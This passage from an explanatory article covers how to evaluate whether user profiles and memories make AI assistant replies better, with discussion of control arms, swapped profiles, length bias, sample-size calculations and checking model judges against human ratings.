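| Resisting the user's bias | 12.0 | 40.3 | 81.3 |

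Reflection removed most of the irrelevant details but recovered only a small part of the lost options. A profile can apparently still influence an answer that no longer mentions it. The questions used to test for irrelevant details could all be answered without knowing the user, so the scores don't measure how often reflection would discard a detail that mattered. Hu and colleagues found that filtering or compressing memories after retrieval brought limited improvement and often made useful personalisation worse.

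Users can't easily restore variety. Tan and colleagues tried asking for diverse answers, rewording the question, making the model's word choices more random and changing how long it reasoned. Rewording helped most, but answers were still less varied with every memory system than without memory.

Ning and colleagues keep the memories but limit what each one may influence. Their system, MemAdapter, first generates different tasks in which a memory might come up and identifies what the memory could justify in each. It then writes an instruction for the current question, for example that the cardiologist's profession may affect the vocabulary but not the choice of treatment, and checks the reply against it. The researchers report better overall results on three benchmarks. The method needs several extra rounds of reasoning, and it relies on a model to judge when personal information is relevant,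 which models have done poorly without training for that task.

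## How to test whether a profile serves the user

A developer who changes how an assistant writes or uses profiles has to find out whether the change leaves users better off. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes close to a good test. In the study, 87 people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved memories about the person and once without. When the model had instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the reply with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, they rated the two replies about the same.

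Few studies manage to have the people profiled judge the replies themselves. But this design can't separate the effect of the memories from the effect of the instruction to use them, and it measures only what people liked on first reading.

### Three meanings of "better"

Suppose another of Nora's spreadsheet formulas breaks, and an assistant could reply in three ways. The first reply is a two-line fix, which suits her taste for short answers but produces a wrong total whenever a row is blank. The second is a longer formula that always works. The third explains the fault and lets her repair it, which takes 15 minutes and annoys her, but lets her fix the next broken formula alone a month later. Nora would pick the first reply on sight, but the second best answers her question, and the third may do her the most good.

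A blind comparison measures immediate preference, but the result depends on how researchers ask. In *PRISM-X*, people's ratings and the prices they would pay agreed on the favourite model 72.3% of the time. Stated preferences agreed with behaviour, such as which model people talked to first, only 30% to 39% of the time. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked raters about two qualities separately. Texts written with the paper's method won 54% to 56% of comparisons on faithfulness to the task and 60% to 61% on matching the user's style.

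Researchers need an answer key or an outcome to judge correctness, such as whether the spreadsheet shows the right total. For effects that appear weeks later, they have to randomly assign people, rather than individual replies, to have a profile or not, because the same person can't be observed over the same period under both conditions. Each person then provides only one data point. With 80% power, a two-group trial needs about 15.7/d² people per group, where d is the effect in standard deviations, or roughly 700 per group for an effect of 0.15. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see any results, or they may be tempted to report whichever one favours the profile.

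### What to compare the tailored reply with

The table lists five versions (usually called arms) of the same responder. The win rates are invented, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Arm | What the responder receives with the question | Win rate against generic |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | A good general prompt | 50% by definition |
| Empty profile | An instruction to personalise, but no user information | 53% |
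| Swapped profile | The instruction and another user's profile | 56% |
| Own profile | The instruction and the user's profile | 58% |
| Raw history | The instruction and the user's past chats | 61% |

With only the first and fourth arms, a developer would credit the profile with all 8 points. The other arms divide them up:

58 − 50 = (53 − 50) + (56 − 53) + (58 − 56) = 3 + 3 + 2.

The instruction accounts for 3 points, and having any profile accounts for another 3. Only 2 points depend on whose profile it is. A stranger's profile can help because many profiles list qualities that nearly everyone likes.

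Testing with an empty profile helps separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of a change in manner. In the DeepMind trial, the instruction alone may have made people less willing to act on advice. Testing with the raw history shows how well the profile writer summarized it. Here the raw history scores 3 points higher than the profile, so the summary has probably lost something useful.

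A test should compare the system that uses a profile with the best generic system the developer can build. A system built to use a profile may work badly when the profile is removed. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, when they trained a model to sort news articles into 15 categories using six past articles linked to the user. Hiding the history from the trained model lowered its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. With the history, it was only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained without any.

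### Whose profile to swap in

Researchers have used swapped profiles for some time. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), for instance, includes a baseline with a random user's profile to control for the effect of having any profile text at all. But the results of Romanova and colleagues show that a random user differs from the actual user in more than identity.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
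|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in the same model | 74.5% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The user's own history beat a random user's by 10.1 points. The random history scored 7.9 points lower than no history did in a model trained without one, so most of the gap came from the harm done by the random history rather than from personalisation. The harm arose mainly because that history covered other topics. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles with category labels, the gap was still 8.7 points. When they built histories from other users' articles with the same categories and similar text, the user's own history led by only 0.9 points.

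Swapping in another user's profile can also make a test of chat replies misleading. If Nora asks about dinner and the swapped profile belongs to a guitarist, the reply may bring up guitars and lose to the one written with her own profile. This would show that the wrong profile does harm, but not that the right one helps. In one experiment with matched and mismatched profiles, the mismatched ones had little effect, but a tester can't assume that will happen again.

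Liu and colleagues sensibly count a profile as personal only if it also beats an empty one. They also compared two kinds of swap, replacing the user's records with those of either random or closely matched users, and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the user's actual text. This measure rose by 0.041 with the user's own records, 0.012 with random users' records and 0.024 with matched users' records. The share of the benefit that looks personal is therefore 71% under the random swap and 41% under the matched swap.

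A very close match has the opposite problem. If the stranger is also a vegetarian who likes short answers, the stranger's profile is largely correct for Nora, and a tie wouldn't mean that profiles are useless. Ideally, the test includes both a random and a similar user. Testers also have to avoid showing one participant's private details to another, for example by assembling the swapped profile from several consenting people's attributes.

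Evaluators should report results separately for people whose data trained the system and for new people. In the news test, the user's own history did 3.2 points better than a similar user's for people in the training data, but 0.65 points better for new people, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Asking users without telling them which is which

Nora should judge the replies to her own questions without knowing which is tailored, and the tester should randomize their order. A reply that mentions her job can reveal that it is tailored, so the tester can ask her at the end which replies she thinks used her data. She should also be allowed to call a tie. Otherwise she has to pick at random when she has no preference, which pulls the win rate towards 50% and hides how often the profile made no difference.

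Tests need to account for reply length separately, because longer replies did better in *PRISM-X*. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, extra headings and greater length predicted a win more strongly than the relevance of the memories did. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave seven assistants short descriptions of real users and had a trained reward model judge the replies. The more an assistant shortened its replies when it had a description, the less often the judge preferred them (a correlation of 0.96). A tester can either compare only replies of similar length or adjust for length statistically. The profile itself may have changed the length, so the result is worth reporting both with and without the adjustment.

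The choice of questions can decide the outcome. Suppose a profile wins 60% of comparisons on the fifth of questions where it matters and 48% on the rest. The overall win rate is then

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 48% = 50.4%.

A test with only relevant questions would give a result of 60%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has a milder form of this problem, because a model first selected, from 100 pairs, the 15 in which memories had changed the reply most. Its results don't describe everyday use, where many pairs would be nearly identical.

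A good test therefore includes plenty of questions for which the generic reply is right, and reports the results for them separately. *SaliMory* (2026) scores good uses of personal information separately from missed opportunities to use it, so a system can't do well by personalising everything or nothing. Some questions should also come from the middle of a conversation. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the judge preferred replies written with a description 50.2% of the time when there was no earlier dialogue and 41.2% when there was some, perhaps because the dialogue already showed what the user wanted.

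### How many comparisons it takes

Let p be the true win rate. For a test at the usual 5% significance level that has an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%, the number of independent comparisons is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)².

Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% requires 784 comparisons, and distinguishing 52% from 50% requires 4,900. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula that also covers sampling several answers to each question.

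One person's comparisons are correlated, because someone who likes tailored replies will tend to choose them repeatedly. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. If each person makes m comparisons, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1.9, so detecting a 55% preference rate takes about 1,490 comparisons from 149 people. The next table shows other ways to reach the same power.

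| Comparisons per person | Total comparisons | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 10 | 1,490 | 149 |
| 30 | 3,060 | 102 |
| 100 | 8,550 | 86 |

Beyond about ten comparisons per person, extra ones add little, and the test needs at least about 78 people however many comparisons each person makes. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports the same pattern in simulations, where statistical power dropped sharply when only a few annotators supplied all the judgments. *AMEL* (2026), a study of language models as judges, corrects for dependence among its 8,387 scores and finds them worth about 870 independent ones.

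Ignoring differences between readers can make a result look more certain than it is. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories by two models. An analysis that allowed only for differences between the stories favoured GPT-5 in at least 99.9% of resamples. The result was not significant once the analysis also allowed for differences between readers.

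Ties further increase the number of people needed, from 149 to about 167 if two of each person's ten comparisons are ties. Inconsistent answers also make a preference harder to detect. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time. This is about the rate expected if each answer had an 80% chance of reflecting a lasting preference, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A lasting preference of 55% would then appear as 53%, which takes about 2,180 independent comparisons to detect.

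By these standards, even the best existing evidence is limited. That study kept 673 judgments with a clear winner, or just under eight per person. If ρ is 0.1, that is enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 57%, but the judgments were split among three versions of the instructions, so the test of each version was less sensitive. The near tie under ordinary instructions is compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

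Telling whether the user's own profile works better than a swapped one is even harder. With the invented win rates of 58% for the user's own profile and 56% for the swapped one, comparing each arm with the generic reply would take about 9,600 independent comparisons per arm. Showing people the two tailored replies side by side takes fewer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reply based on the user's own profile would win 52% of these comparisons, so 4,900 would be enough.

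### Users who gain and users who lose

A 55% win rate for tailored replies could mean that every user slightly prefers them. It could also mean that 60 out of 100 users prefer them 65% of the time and the other 40 only 40% of the time (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 40 = 55). In the second case, those 40 would be happier with the profile turned off, but the average doesn't show this.

Ten comparisons per user, with 149 users, are enough to tell the two cases apart. If every user's true win rate were 55%, chance alone would give the observed win rates a standard deviation of about 16 points. In the second case, where true rates vary between users, it would be about 20 points.

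The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the same spread. If the average win rate is 55%, a ρ of 0.1 means that users' true win rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. A developer who plans a test with these values is therefore assuming that about 37% of users prefer the generic reply more often than not, if the win rates follow a bell curve.

Ten comparisons per person are too few to identify who benefits from tailored replies. Someone with no preference has a 17% chance of choosing the tailored reply seven or more times. A safer method is to use half of each person's comparisons to guess who benefits and the other half to check the guess.

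Such results can easily mislead. Romanova and colleagues had about five test articles per user, and the tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total. The concentration was almost identical when they reshuffled the results so that every user had the same underlying effect, so the 51% figure doesn't establish that personalisation matters only to a small minority. The spread between users was slightly wider in the real data than in the reshuffled data, so some real differences probably existed, but the researchers couldn't tell which users benefited.

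Grouping users gives more data per estimate. Hong and colleagues' judge preferred the replies written with a description 45.2% of the time overall, but 62.8% for users who often gave feedback of both kinds and 38.1% for those who gave little. These are a model's predictions, and the users might disagree. Averages can also hide differences between the models that write the replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the reply with memories more often than the one without when Claude Opus 5 wrote both (48.1% against 36.5%), but less often when Gemini 3.1 Pro did (30.7% against 59.5%).

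### When a cheaper test is enough

Participants in that study earned about $7 each for a half-hour task. At that rate, 149 people would cost around $1,040 before fees, which is affordable for one decision. Detecting a 52% win rate with ten comparisons each would take 931 people and about $6,500, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions. The developer can first use automated tests to discard the worst ones. Automated tests are also enough for faults that can be checked against a known answer.

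A language model should stand in for people in judging preferences only after its judgments have been checked against the users' own ratings on the same task, even if it has generally agreed with people before. On pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the reply with memories 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 as judge chose it 67.2% of the time and a standard reward model 81.1%. GPT-5.2 matched the participants' individual choices about 58% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "without memories".

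Hong and colleagues did run such a check before using their judge. They collected 800 pairs of replies for which users of a Chinese assistant had shown a preference by choosing one reply or asking for a new one. Prompted language models matched these preferences 55% to 65% of the time. The trained reward model matched 76.9% of them, or 81.9% when given a description of the user, and hired annotators matched 82.7%. A weakness of the check is that it assumes users preferred the new reply to the one it replaced.

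A swapped profile can also test the judge. Hong and colleagues' judge preferred the generic reply in 62.5% of comparisons when it had no description of the user, and in 54.8% when it had the correct one. Using a scrambled description instead removed 57% of this 7.7-point drop. The remaining 3 points or so came from giving the judge any description at all.

A small sample of human ratings can correct a judge's steady bias. Suppose the judge favours tailored replies in 67% of 10,000 pairs. Users also rated 500 of those pairs, and they favoured the tailored reply in 46% of them, while the judge favoured it in 66%. Subtracting this 20-point excess from 67% gives an estimate of 47%. In this simple form, the correction is more precise than the 500 human ratings alone only if the judge agrees with users on more than about 75% of pairs. Hong and colleagues' reward model would meet that threshold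 on its own task, but GPT-5.2 would fall far short.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also describes a judge trained on the participants' choices. The judge correctly predicted 72.8% of new people's choices. Its accuracy was 82.2% for replies by Claude but 66.0% for replies by GPT-5.2, so a developer who changes the model that writes the replies has to check the judge again.
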